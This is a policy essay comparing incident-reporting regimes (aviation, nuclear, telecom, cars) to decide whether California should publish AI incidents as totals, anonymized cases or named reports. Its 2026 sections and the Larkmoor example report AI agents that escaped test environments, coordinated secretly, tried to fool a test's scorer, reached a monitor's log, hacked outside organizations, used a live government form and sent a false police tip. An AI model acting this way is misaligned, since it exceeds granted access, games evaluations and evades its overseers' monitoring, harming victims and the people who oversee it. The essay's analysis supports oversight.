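ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, has published yearly summaries of telecom incidents for more than a decade. Under Article 40 of the European Electronic Communications Code, telecom companies had to report significant incidents to their national authority, and each authority sent a yearly summary to ENISA and the European Commission. ENISA combined the incidents, usually 150 or more a year from nearly thirty countries, and published totals by cause, service affected and "user hours" lost (users affected multiplied by the length of the disruption). These totals show that system failures, such as faulty software, cause serious disruption far more often than attacks do. ENISA's summaries don't name the companies, so customers can't use them to choose a more reliable provider.

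ENISA can also weigh incidents by size, which OES would find difficult. User hours let a reader distinguish a year of many small failures from a year with one huge failure. No comparable unit exists for cases where an AI agent deceives its developer but harms nobody, so a count would treat a brief, clumsy deception the same as a sophisticated one.

The EU's NIS2 Directive replaced the telecom rule in October 2024 and extended its approach to many more industries. National authorities now send ENISA anonymized and aggregated data every three months, including data on near misses. SB 53 requires developers to report few near misses.

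The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) is the American law with wording closest to California's. Companies in industries such as energy and healthcare will have to report a substantial cyberattack to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours, and a ransom payment within 24. CISA must publish quarterly reports containing "aggregated, anonymized observations, findings, and recommendations". Readers should be able to learn how attackers are getting in and what to do about it, but not which companies they attacked. OES's yearly report doesn't have to include findings or recommendations.

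CISA cannot compel these reports until a final rule takes effect. It proposed one in April 2024 and had until October 2025 to finish it, but in September 2025 it moved its target to May 2026. The proposal would cover roughly 316,000 organizations. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* cites an estimate that administering and reviewing the reports would cost CISA billions of dollars over ten years, although the expected benefits were far greater.

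CIRCIA is a poor guide for AI because the organizations that report under it play a different role in the incidents and are far more numerous. A hospital that reports a ransomware attack is usually the victim of an outsider, so hiding its name spares it further harm, but a frontier developer reports what its own model did, and hiding its name may protect the party responsible. CISA also has to aggregate because no legislator could read reports from hundreds of thousands of organizations. OES will hear from a handful of developers, and a legislator could probably read all their reports in an afternoon unless the definition widens a great deal.

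The small number of developers also weakens the protection that totals give. The Select Agent Program could disclose that it had referred one laboratory to USDA investigators in 2024 over its inventory records, because it could have been any of 230 registered laboratories. If OES disclosed that one frontier developer had lost control of a model, readers would know it was one of only a few companies.

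## The case for publishing incidents one by one without names

An aggregate total leaves out how each failure happened, even when it protects every company involved. People who favour de-identified case reports think these details are what help others prevent the next failure, so the public should get them with the names removed. The best-known scheme of this kind is NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which collects accounts of close calls from pilots and others and publishes many of them. In a paper from about 2002 recommending its model to other industries, NASA ASRS argued that there is "no substitute for knowing why" a system failed or a person made a mistake.

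NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) exists because one airline's warning did not reach another. In October 1974 a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington, misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. They discovered the mistake after landing and reported it to United, which warned its own pilots. Six weeks later the crew of TWA Flight 514 made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing everyone on board. According to NASA ASRS's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), no system existed at the time for passing such a warning to other airlines.

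The TWA crew needed to know that pilots were misreading this particular approach. They couldn't have learned that from a national count of early descents, and they didn't need to know that the pilots worked for United.

### How NASA's system works

The FAA pays for ASRS, but NASA has run it since 1976, after the FAA briefly tried a scheme of its own. NASA's analysts are active and retired pilots, and retired air traffic controllers and mechanics. To avoid conflicts of interest, NASA does not let them hold continuing jobs with the FAA or an airline.

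ASRS accepts reports from anyone about anything they think compromised safety, however minor. It received 11,992 reports in June 2026, according to NASA ASRS's *General Aviation in Complex Airspace* (2026). Nearly half came from airline and air taxi pilots, and most of the rest came from flight attendants and from pilots who fly privately or for businesses. ASRS has received more than 2.3 million reports since it opened in April 1976.

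NASA ASRS's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes what happens to a report:

1. Two analysts read it within five working days and categorize it. If it describes a continuing hazard, they may send a de-identified alert to an organization that can fix it.
2. Analysts combine reports about the same event into one record and choose which records to study in full.
3. An analyst may telephone the person who filed the report to clarify what happened.
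4. Analysts remove the identifying details and code the event under standard headings. NASA returns the top strip of the form, which carries the reporter's name, as proof of filing.
5. After a final check, the record enters a public database and NASA destroys the original report.

NASA can telephone the pilot only because it knows, for a short time, who filed the report. If pilots reported anonymously, analysts would have only the written report to work with.

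The returned strip can save a pilot from a fine or a licence suspension. If the pilot broke a rule by accident and reported it to NASA within 10 days, the FAA may still find a violation, but it will impose neither penalty. This waiver is not available to a pilot whom the FAA has found in violation in the previous five years, and it does not cover accidents, crimes or events that show the pilot is not competent to fly. FAA's *14 C.F.R. § 91.25*, which separately bans the use of the reports themselves in enforcement, also excludes accidents and crimes. NASA forwards reports of either to the authorities with the reporter's name attached. SB 53 offers developers no comparable waiver.

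NASA had sent more than 8,150 alerts by April 2026. It cannot order recipients to act on them, but some do. After one alert about confusing taxiway markings, Los Angeles International Airport decided to enlarge and move a painted "X" so that pilots would not mistake a closed area for an open one. After another, the FAA discovered that two of its charts showed different directions for the same holding pattern, and promised to correct them.

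Anyone can search the public database, but it holds only the reports that analysts selected. Flight Safety Foundation quotes the program as saying that it tries to choose "the top layer" for public use and lacks the money to process more. An old InvestigateWest article said that NASA fully processed 20% of reports. If OES published only some of its cases, it would need to explain how it chose them.

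NASA also publishes a monthly bulletin, *CALLBACK*, which gets more than 1.5 million reads a year. The August 2026 issue contains five accounts of trouble in crowded airspace, mostly in the reporters' own words. In some issues, such as NASA ASRS's *What Would You Have Done?* (2025), readers see the first half of a story and decide how they would respond before reading the rest.

In slides, NASA (2025) reported that 3.6% of reports shorter than 170 words were candidates for this exercise, compared with 29.3% of longer ones. This is a bad sign for the "short and plain statement" that SB 53 requires, which a developer could easily write in fewer than 170 words. A longer report isn't automatically more instructive, but a very short one has little room to describe the order in which things went wrong.

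### A published report

In November 2025, a small plane carrying a student pilot, an instructor and a second student in the back seat nearly collided with another small plane while coming in to land. All three reported it, and analysts merged their accounts into a single record, number 2304582 in NASA's ASRS database.

| Detail | What the published record contains |
|---|---|
| Airport | "ZZZ" |
| Runway | "XX", with the left and right runways distinguished |
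| Date and time | November 2025, between noon and 6 p.m. |
| People | Their roles, such as instructor and student, but no names |
| Flying school | "FBO", a general term for a business that serves private aircraft |
| Aircraft | The models of both planes |
| What happened | Three full accounts |
| Cause | "Human Factors" and "Procedure", plus the reporters' own explanations |

ASRS uses "ZZZ" for so many airports that it has become a joke among pilots, as AOPA's *Safety through confidentiality* explains.

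According to the accounts, the other pilot seemed to have followed the wrong plane and turned towards the runway too early. An alarm went off in the cockpit. The student at the controls stopped the descent to stay clear of the other plane, and the student in the back spotted it just below the right wing. The instructor, who was also looking for it, glanced at the instruments and saw that their own plane had slowed to about 63 knots. The instructor took control, applied full power, climbed and turned left, and the tower moved them to the parallel runway. The student who had been flying learned only later, from radar data, how close the two planes had been.

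A category table would reduce these accounts to "near mid-air collision; cause: human factors". The accounts themselves are more useful to a flying instructor, because they show that a student who levels off to avoid another plane may also let their own plane get too slow. She can teach this to her students without knowing the airport or the school.

The record also lacks the other pilot's account, because all three reporters were in the same plane. NASA does not verify reports, and the FAA warns that some people may file them to minimize their own blame. De-identified AI cases would be similarly one-sided if OES relied only on the developer's account. Larkmoor would describe how its agent got into a university's server, but readers would not hear from the university unless OES had called it.

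Analysts sometimes leave the location in a report. In the August bulletin, an air traffic controller begs for a review of a particular approach to Teterboro Airport, near New York, where small planes can cross the path of landing jets. The report would have been useless without the airport's name. NASA also stopped removing each aircraft's make and model in 1995. Its analysts can often identify the place or machine that caused the problem while still protecting the people and organizations involved.

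### Why aviation supports cases more than totals

ASRS publishes the number of reports it receives, but the FAA says its data "should not generally be used to determine distributions or trends". The FAA adds that the data may be very effective for finding hazards and the early signs of accidents. Some groups are more willing to report than others, and many people never report. Monthly reports rose from about 400 in the system's first days to almost 12,000 in June 2026 while airline travel became much safer, so an increase in reports does not necessarily mean an increase in danger.

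SB 53 requires developers to report incidents, which should reduce underreporting, but each developer still decides whether an incident meets the definition. A case report is useful even if nobody knows how many similar incidents went unreported.

The evidence that ASRS has prevented accidents is weaker than its reputation suggests. NASA credits the system with contributing considerably to the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bars airline crews from non-essential tasks and conversation during critical parts of a flight. It also credits the system with changing the term for the second pilot from "pilot not flying" to "pilot monitoring", which reminds that pilot to keep watching. But these are NASA's own claims, and NASA concedes that nobody can know how many accidents a reporting system has prevented.

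Many of the documented fixes also came from private alerts rather than the public database. Los Angeles International Airport would have repainted its taxiway whether or not the public could read about the problem. Someone who prefers publishing only totals could acknowledge everything ASRS has achieved and still argue that OES should send the details only to the people who can use them.

### When companies or governments file the reports

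Another important difference from California's scheme is that individuals, such as pilots, file ASRS reports, and they don't answer to shareholders. In its paper, NASA ASRS warns that organizations running their own reporting schemes may be tempted to suppress information that embarrasses them or helps a competitor. Airlines have partly overcome this problem. By September 2010, 59 of them had employee reporting programs that sent reports to ASRS, according to NASA slides.

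Three other systems are closer to California's because companies or governments submit the reports.

| System | Who reports | What the public can read |
|---|---|---|
| EU aviation occurrences, under Regulation 376/2014 | Aviation companies and their staff report to national authorities, which pool the reports in a European repository | Yearly national reviews with totals, and individual anonymized reports if an authority chooses to publish them |
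| International Reporting System for Operating Experience, for nuclear power plants | National authorities report to a system run by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency | Digests every few years that describe selected events |
| eMARS, for chemical accidents | EU governments report to the European Commission | A searchable database of individual accidents |

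The European aviation regulation is the most useful model for California's drafters. It requires each country to publish a yearly review containing "aggregated and anonymised information", which is nearly the wording of SB 53, but it also explicitly allows authorities to publish anonymized reports of individual occurrences. A similar sentence in SB 53 would remove the doubt about whether OES can publish case reports.

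The regulation also defines anonymization, which SB 53 does not, as removing personal details, the names of the organizations involved and anything else from which a reader could infer who they are. Once a company has identified a safety risk, it must send its preliminary analysis within 30 days of notifying the authority and should normally send its final results within three months. An authority that wants to publish a case can therefore usually include the cause.

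In the nuclear system, regulators and other experts in participating countries can read full reports, including causes and lessons. Access is restricted, which is meant to encourage them to be open with each other. The public gets digests that recount selected events, usually without naming the plant. The IAEA also runs separate systems for fuel facilities and research reactors, as Wei and Heim note, so that people read about failures in facilities like their own.

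eMARS is the best precedent for publishing cases one by one. Under the EU's Seveso III Directive, governments must report major accidents at plants that handle large quantities of dangerous chemicals, within a year at the latest. They should also report near misses that are of particular technical interest. The public entries describe the accident, its causes and the lessons, and leave out the company's name. A large explosion will of course have been in the news, so some entries are easy to match to a company. The database can still be useful, since an engineer looking for lessons has no reason to care whether someone else can work out which plant it was.

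These systems show that regulators can collect detailed accounts from companies as well as individuals. They provide weaker evidence for publication, because only eMARS routinely releases individual cases to the public. The aviation regulation allows this but does not require it, and the nuclear digests cover only selected cases.

### Proposals for AI

AI researchers proposed sharing incidents several years before SB 53. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage et al., 2020), a report with 59 authors, recommended that developers share more information about AI incidents, including through collaborative channels. *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (Avin, Belfield et al., 2021) explained why developers would be reluctant. A company that discloses its failures damages its reputation, and it can't be sure that its competitors will disclose theirs. Each developer is better off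 staying quiet, even though all of them might benefit if everyone shared.

Avin and colleagues suggested that, until regulation required sharing, developers could disclose incidents anonymously to a trusted third party. This arrangement would need a secure portal and a transparent process for collecting and anonymizing the information. SB 53 now requires sharing and provides such a portal, at least for a narrow set of incidents, but it does not provide a published process for turning a confidential report into something the public can learn from.

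They pointed to the AI Incident Database, then an experiment by the Partnership on AI, which gathers incidents from public sources and from developers. Wei and Heim concluded in 2025 that such databases often lack the information needed to learn from incidents, and that developers have not supported them enough. Most of the AI Incident Database's top contributors came from civil society. People outside a company can rarely explain why its system failed, so a database that depends on them will mostly contain descriptions of harm.

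Wei and Heim suggest that resolving the conflict between learning and accountability could take more than one reporting system. One option they describe combines a voluntary scheme for learning, like the FAA's, with a separate one in which citizens' reports could lead to audits by regulators. Bills introduced in Congress in 2024 would have directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to set up or explore voluntary AI incident reporting. NIST sets technical standards but does not regulate AI developers, so it could play the role in AI incident reporting that NASA plays in aviation.

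Some developers already share information privately. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, announced that its member companies had agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. This should help the members, but a developer outside the group could miss a warning that others already have, as TWA did in 1974.

A confidential scheme for near misses would collect many events that SB 53 does not cover. Suppose an engineer at Larkmoor had noticed the open proxy before any agent used it. The company would have nothing to report, and the law's protections for employees probably wouldn't cover a proxy she fixed the same day. Under a scheme like ASRS, she could describe what she found in a few paragraphs, and an analyst might notice that engineers at two other companies had made the same mistake.

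### Few developers with different systems

Critics of the comparison with aviation can point out that there are many airlines and they fail in similar ways. Thousands of crews fly the same aircraft into the same airports, so one crew's mistake is a warning to all of them. Only a handful of companies develop frontier models, and each builds its own models, tools and test environments, so no other company has Larkmoor's proxy.

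The small number of developers is a bigger problem for publishing totals than for publishing individual cases. A yearly total of four incidents is too small to reveal a trend, but four good accounts could teach other developers a great deal. ASRS needs an enormous operation because it receives thousands of unverified reports a month, whereas OES has so few incidents that it could investigate each one properly. If OES also accepted near misses, it would have more accounts to choose from.

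OES has good reason to publish incidents because it could not easily list in advance everyone who needs to learn from them. The university whose server Larkmoor's agent used needs to know how such agents get in, and so do companies that sell monitoring software, outside evaluators and developers too small for the law to cover. Sharing findings privately with other developers, as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* suggested, would not reach all of them.

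Differences between systems matter more for some failures than for others. The exact setting that fixed Larkmoor's proxy is useless to anyone else, but any company that runs agents should check whether an agent can write to the log its monitor reads. Chemical plants probably differ from one another more than AI developers do, but eMARS still collects reports of their accidents because mistakes in maintenance or supervision can happen at any plant. An editor would need technical staff to highlight the part of each AI case that applies elsewhere. ASRS employs experienced pilots and controllers for the same reason.

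AI also changes faster than aviation or nuclear power. A digest every few years can work for reactors that run for decades, but a developer may replace an AI model within months. If OES publishes an incident a year later, it may involve a model nobody uses any more. Case reports would be more useful if OES released each one as soon as the developer had fixed the problem, instead of holding them until January.

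The hardest problem is that an AI model's name identifies its developer. NASA can publish the model of an aircraft because many people fly it and the manufacturer usually doesn't file the report. A frontier developer builds the model, often operates it, and files the report. OES would have to leave out the model's name, and sometimes other details that would let readers recognise the company. The account of Larkmoor's incident would lose little, since most of the lesson concerns the proxy and the log. If the cause were how Larkmoor had trained L-4, a useful account would have to describe that training, which the company would call a trade secret. If OES agreed, SB 53 would require it to leave that part out.

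## The case for naming the developer

The argument for naming developers is that customers, investors, courts and legislators can act only if they know which company was involved. An anonymized case report can teach an engineer how to prevent an accident, but it can't help a customer decide whether to keep buying from the company that had it.

Publishing only totals also hides which developers are careful and which are careless. Suppose five developers report 40 incidents in a year, 36 of them from one company, Larkmoor. A reader who sees only the total has to suspect all five equally, so the other four get blame that belongs to Larkmoor. A careful developer therefore has its own reason to want the names published.

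### Who would use the names

According to *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Dickinson Wright, one large AI provider's updated contract makes business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. A hospital that signs such a contract bears the risk of an agent misbehaving, so it would want to know how often that provider's agents have misbehaved.

Investors in publicly traded companies already have a right to named disclosure of some incidents. These companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors, according to CNA's *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*. Anthropic filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public, and the sale would bring it under this rule. But an agent's escape may worry engineers and still not be material to investors if it costs the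 developer little.

After OpenAI admitted in July that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, several people called for more openness. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Institute said that the government needs to see what AI companies are building and "cannot rely on hoping AI companies volunteer useful safety information", as Common Dreams reported. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, said that no single company working in secret would solve AI safety. Neither asked the state to publish every incident report under the company's name, and confidential reports could meet Wildeford's demand.

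State officials have come closer to the argument for naming, because they had a company to pursue. A coalition of 15 states demanded transparency and accountability from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) followed with a subpoena on 24 August. Under SB 53, developers report to California, so officials in other states would not have known which company to contact if OpenAI had not identified itself.

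### What developers disclosed in 2026

When Hugging Face made the July attack public on the 16th, it had caught an autonomous AI agent in its systems but did not know whose it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the attack had come from models it was testing.

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own tests almost immediately. Anthropic began on 23 July, suspended all its cybersecurity evaluations that day and had found three break-ins by 24 July, according to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*. The review covered more than 141,000 test runs, as PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026) reports. The earliest break-in dated from April, and two of the three victims had not noticed anything,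 according to State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests*. Anthropic published its findings on 30 July and encouraged other developers to do similar reviews.

Hugging Face's account had been public for a week without prompting this review, while OpenAI's prompted it within two days. More than the developer's name, Anthropic needed to know that the agents had escaped from a developer's own test. It could have learned that from the sentence "a frontier developer's models broke out of a test environment and attacked another company," but only if the sentence had been published in July. An annual report due in January would have been far too late.

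According to OpenAI's fuller account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, one of its teams had noticed in late May that agents were leaving each other messages and reaching the internet when they should not have been able to. The leaders who dealt with a related security incident in early July did not know how significant this was. OpenAI discovered the attack on Hugging Face only after an alert on 19 July, about a week after it happened. Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) recounts that two days before that alert, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data.

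On the same day, METR, a research organization that tests AI agents, published an investigation it had carried out with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation but found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents were mostly trying to find out how a test was scored so that they could fool the scorer, whereas many press accounts had described an attempt to steal the test's answers.

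In September, OpenAI reported that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with the Securities and Exchange Commission and Census Bureau websites, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website after a practice version of the form failed to load. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, adds that another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic noticed the tip in late September and told the police in early October. The police criticized the delay.

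NPR reports that Meta, too, has said its AI systems hacked into places they shouldn't have, but mentions no such admission by Google. When disclosure is voluntary, a company that hasn't disclosed an incident may have had none, may not have looked for one, or may have found one and told nobody.

### Which lessons needed a name

Most of the engineering lessons from these disclosures would have been just as useful without the developer's name.

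| What the public learned | Is it useful without the name? | What the name adds |
|---|---|---|
| Agents with tasks they couldn't solve took increasingly risky approaches | Yes | Very little |
| Agents that were supposed to work alone pooled their discoveries | Yes | Very little |
| A model that couldn't load a practice form used the real one | Yes | Very little |
| One team saw warning signs, but the leaders handling a later incident didn't grasp them | Yes, as a warning to other companies | Whether OpenAI corrects the problem, and whether it happens there again |
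| A developer took about two months to notice a false police tip | Partly | Whose monitoring the police and customers should question |
| One developer told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times | Barely | Which company has to explain the number |
| A developer allegedly misled the public about how safely it tested models | No | The public statements to compare with its conduct |

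The first lesson is based on a figure that OpenAI could have released anonymously. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and these 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board during the attack. Any developer could respond to this figure without knowing whose agents had failed. It could remove impossible tasks from its tests or give agents an acceptable way to give up.

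Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several occasions before the breach when OpenAI missed or failed to act on signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. A safety manager elsewhere can learn from this, without knowing the company's name, that the people who respond to security incidents need to hear about odd agent behaviour. But a customer will want to know whether the same company ignores the next warning, and can find out only if both reports name it.

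Names also let outsiders check one account of an incident against another. Forlini compared OpenAI's report with the one Hugging Face had published in July and found OpenAI's much less technical. She also noticed that OpenAI had left out the instructions it gave the agents. If the accounts had been anonymous, she could not have been sure that they described the same event.

Knowing whose agents were involved can also help explain earlier incidents. In May, an attack forced RubyGems, a registry of shared software, to pause new signups. According to Dickinson Wright, independent researchers later tied the attack to OpenAI's agents, partly because some of the packages involved had "oai" in their names. OpenAI has said it is investigating.

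Victims of an incident need the developer's name more than anyone else, because they have to find out what an agent took and whether it can get back in. The developer can tell them privately. On 27 July, three days before it told the public, Anthropic notified the three organizations its models had broken into. It then publicly named itself and its models but not the victims, and the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic’s Claude AI hacks three companies without authorization* could describe them only as "three unnamed companies". OES could also name the developer but not the victims in its reports, which would hold the developer responsible without embarrassing the organizations it had harmed.

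### California's suit against OpenAI

In September 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of OpenAI that began with an incident the company had disclosed itself. He served a subpoena around the end of that month. He also asked anyone with information about the incident, or similar ones, to contact his office, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). People could hardly have responded to that request if the company had not been named.

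OpenAI said at the time that it looked forward to giving the state information. Bonta's complaint, filed on 16 November, accuses the company of responding with "just a smattering of publicly available information, self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen redacted communications. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) takes the quotation from the news site CyberScoop and adds that the attorney general's office is still waiting for detailed answers about the 80 or more times OpenAI admits losing control of its agents.

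IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that the company reported these 80 incidents as losses of control during testing, and that nobody has confirmed them as 80 separate cyberattacks. Bonta's office nevertheless refers to "at least 80 cyber incidents". The figure is aggregated but not anonymized, so the public knows whom to ask about it but not how serious most of the incidents were. It also comes without comparable figures for other developers. OpenAI may have lost control of its agents more often than its competitors did, or it may have run more tests or searched its records more thoroughly.

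Both of the state's claims depend on identifying OpenAI, but for different reasons. Under the Unfair Competition Law, the state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its testing, so a court has to compare the company's promises with what it did. The public nuisance claim requires the court to weigh the potential harm of OpenAI's testing against the testing's social value. The incidents cited in the complaint include one in June, when OpenAI's models allegedly obtained non-public data from Australian government websites.

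The state wants court orders, the return of money gained through unfair competition, and civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted 80 violations, each defendant would owe $200,000, which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. An order to change how it tests models or to give up profits would matter much more. No court has ruled on the allegations, and OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general.

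The case only partly supports the claim that courts need published names. Bonta could question the company himself, so he did not need a public report to find out about the 80 incidents. A private victim can't demand a company's records before suing and first has to work out whom to sue. The public also benefited from the suit, since the complaint revealed more incidents than OpenAI had disclosed. But if people have to wait for a lawsuit, they will learn such things late and only about companies that a prosecutor chooses to sue.

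### How regulators name nuclear plants and car companies

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American nuclear power plants, has long published incident reports that name the plant. Its rules have required operators to notify it within one hour of declaring an emergency, and within four or eight hours of some less serious events. Operators usually have four hours to report an unplanned automatic shutdown, for example. The NRC posts these notifications on its website, with the reactor involved and a short description. If the operator later concludes that the event was not reportable, it can retract the notification, and the NRC publishes the retraction.

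For many of these events, the operator must also report the cause and corrective action in writing within 60 days. The NRC normally publishes this report too, but withholds protected security information. Under a similar system, the public would have read within a day or so that Larkmoor's agent had left its test environment, and two months later that Larkmoor had moved the monitoring log out of the agent's reach. Engineers would find the second report more useful, and anyone who had seen the first could read it.

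Nuclear operators share information in confidence even though they are also named publicly. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, evaluates plants privately and circulates lessons among its members. A state could name AI developers in short public notices and still let their engineers exchange more sensitive details privately.

The NRC stations its own inspectors at every operating plant, so an operator that kept quiet about an event would run a serious risk of getting caught. Because OES has no inspectors inside AI developers, a company that wanted to keep its name out of a public notice could more easily decide that nothing reportable had happened.

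California already has a precedent in automated vehicles. For years, its Department of Motor Vehicles has required companies testing these vehicles to report within 10 days any collision that causes injury, death or property damage. It posts the reports online under the company's name. A resident who sees one company's cars on her street can look up that company's collisions, which she could not do with a statewide total.

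Named reports can still be misleading. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise. The Cruise car struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. Cruise later admitted giving federal regulators a false report that left out the dragging, and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. The public knew which company was involved, but investigators had to establish what its car had done.

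The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued a standing order in 2021 that requires companies to report crashes involving driverless cars and some cars whose automated systems assist a human driver. NHTSA publishes the reports with the company's name, but a company can ask it to withhold three kinds of information as confidential: the version of the driving system, whether the car was in conditions the system was designed for, and the written account of the crash. Tesla has often had its written accounts withheld, while Waymo has generally let the public read its own.

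NHTSA amended the order in June 2025 but kept both the company names and the redactions. It gave companies five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes and stopped requiring reports of some less serious crashes involving driver-assistance systems. A heavily redacted report under this order is almost the reverse of a de-identified case report, because readers can find out which company's car crashed but not why. They can therefore hold the company to account only for having had a crash.

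Even crash counts are hard to compare between companies. NHTSA warns that its data do not show how far each company's vehicles travelled, and some companies receive crash data from their cars automatically while others rely on complaints. AI incident reports that name the developer would have the same problems. A developer that ran a million tests and searched them all for incidents could appear worse than one that ran a thousand and searched none. Publishing the number of tests alongside the number of incidents would help, if developers could agree on what counts as a test.

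### Bills in Congress

Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act in October 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, developers would face civil and criminal liability for hacking by their agents if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. State attorneys general could also sue to stop them. MeriTalk describes no duty to publish incidents, with or without names, so the bill would make a developer's name public only indirectly, when somebody took it to court.

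In a lawsuit, a report that named the developer of an AI agent that had escaped before would help prove that the developer knew what its agents could do. Even an anonymous case report might help a plaintiff, who could argue that every developer had reason to know about the danger once the report was public. A total count of incidents would be much weaker evidence, because it wouldn't show that an agent had hacked anything.

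Other bills show much the same split between lawsuits and reports to the government. Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would require developers of the most advanced models to report dangerous incidents to the Department of Commerce within seven days. Commerce would have to tell congressional leaders about the most serious ones within 48 hours (Gladewater Mirror, *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*). The bill includes protections for sensitive information, and the *Mirror* mentions no public register.

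The Trump administration has also concentrated on getting reports to officials. In October its Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force, announced that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and began designing a process for reporting these incidents to federal officials. Three federal agencies then published voluntary guidance that calls for root-cause analysis and creates channels for sharing incidents and near misses with the agencies. Hoefer expects such records to be useful to evaluators, insurers and courts. Insurers and courts would need to know which company a record concerned.

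### The limits of voluntary disclosure

OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily published most of what the public knows about their incidents, and they decided how much to disclose. OpenAI decided which dates METR's investigation would cover and could remove any non-public information from the published version. It also limited METR to 30 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning. METR reports that it received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and that, except where noted, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions.

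METR was also worried about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in. Its researchers acknowledge that this worry affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. Their candour is admirable, but the admission shows how hard it is for outsiders to investigate a developer that can decline to invite them next time.

Lawsuits could make developers less willing to publish anything. Hoefer points out that a candid report, which explains what failed and when the company found out, could be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. NPR reports that California's complaint draws on OpenAI's own disclosures. This may persuade other companies to publish less.

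This had not obviously happened by November. Bonta said in September that he was examining Anthropic as well as OpenAI, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*, and Anthropic still disclosed the visa applications and the false police tip in October. But an investigation is less frightening than a lawsuit, and California had not yet sued anyone then.

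Supporters of naming can reply that if voluntary disclosure is fragile, the law should make it compulsory. This would stop developers from gaining an advantage over competitors by staying silent, but it would not guarantee a full account, as Cruise's false report and Tesla's redactions show. According to The Decoder, METR has proposed that developers track incidents systematically and that independent researchers with access to the models involved and their training data lead or review investigations of the worst ones. These researchers could check a named report before the public relied on it, provided the developer could not choose the scope of the investigation or withdraw the invitation to investigate.

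## Whether an unnamed developer can be recognised

Leaving a developer's name out of a report protects the developer only if readers can't work out who it is. Anyone who follows the industry can list the handful of developers that report to OES, whereas a pilot who reports to NASA is one of thousands.

Readers can learn a company's secrets without identifying it in any particular record. *Statistical Policy Working Paper 22*, a US government guide to protecting confidential statistics that a newer toolkit has since replaced, distinguishes three kinds of disclosure:

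- Identity disclosure: the reader works out which company a record concerns.
- Attribute disclosure: the reader learns something confidential about a company.
- Inferential disclosure: the reader can estimate something about a company more accurately than before.

A yearly total can cause attribute disclosure. If OES published a total of zero incidents, readers would know that Larkmoor had reported none. If it published a higher total and said that every frontier developer had reported at least one incident, readers would know this about each developer, even though OES had named none of them.

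Under the guide, agencies should keep the risk of disclosure very low even when readers combine the published figures with other public information. Federal law protects statistical data in any form that would let someone reasonably infer, directly or indirectly, who supplied it. SB 53 requires OES to anonymize its report but doesn't specify whether that means removing the names or preventing such inferences.

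### How quickly details identify a company

Suppose an incident happened at one of six developers, A to F, each with probability 1/6. OES publishes an account in which the agent was handling travel bookings. Developer A uses agents for this far more than its competitors do, so the detail is six times as likely to appear in an account of an incident at A as in one at any other developer. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, A gets a weight of six and each of the other five a weight of one. The probability that the incident happened at A is therefore 6/(6 + 5) = 6/11, or 55%.

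A second detail in the account is that the developer rents computers from a particular supplier. If it is independent of the first and equally strong, A's weight is multiplied by six again, and the probability rises to 36/(36 + 5) = 36/41, or 88%. A third such detail would make it almost certain. With 60 developers, the same details would reveal much less.

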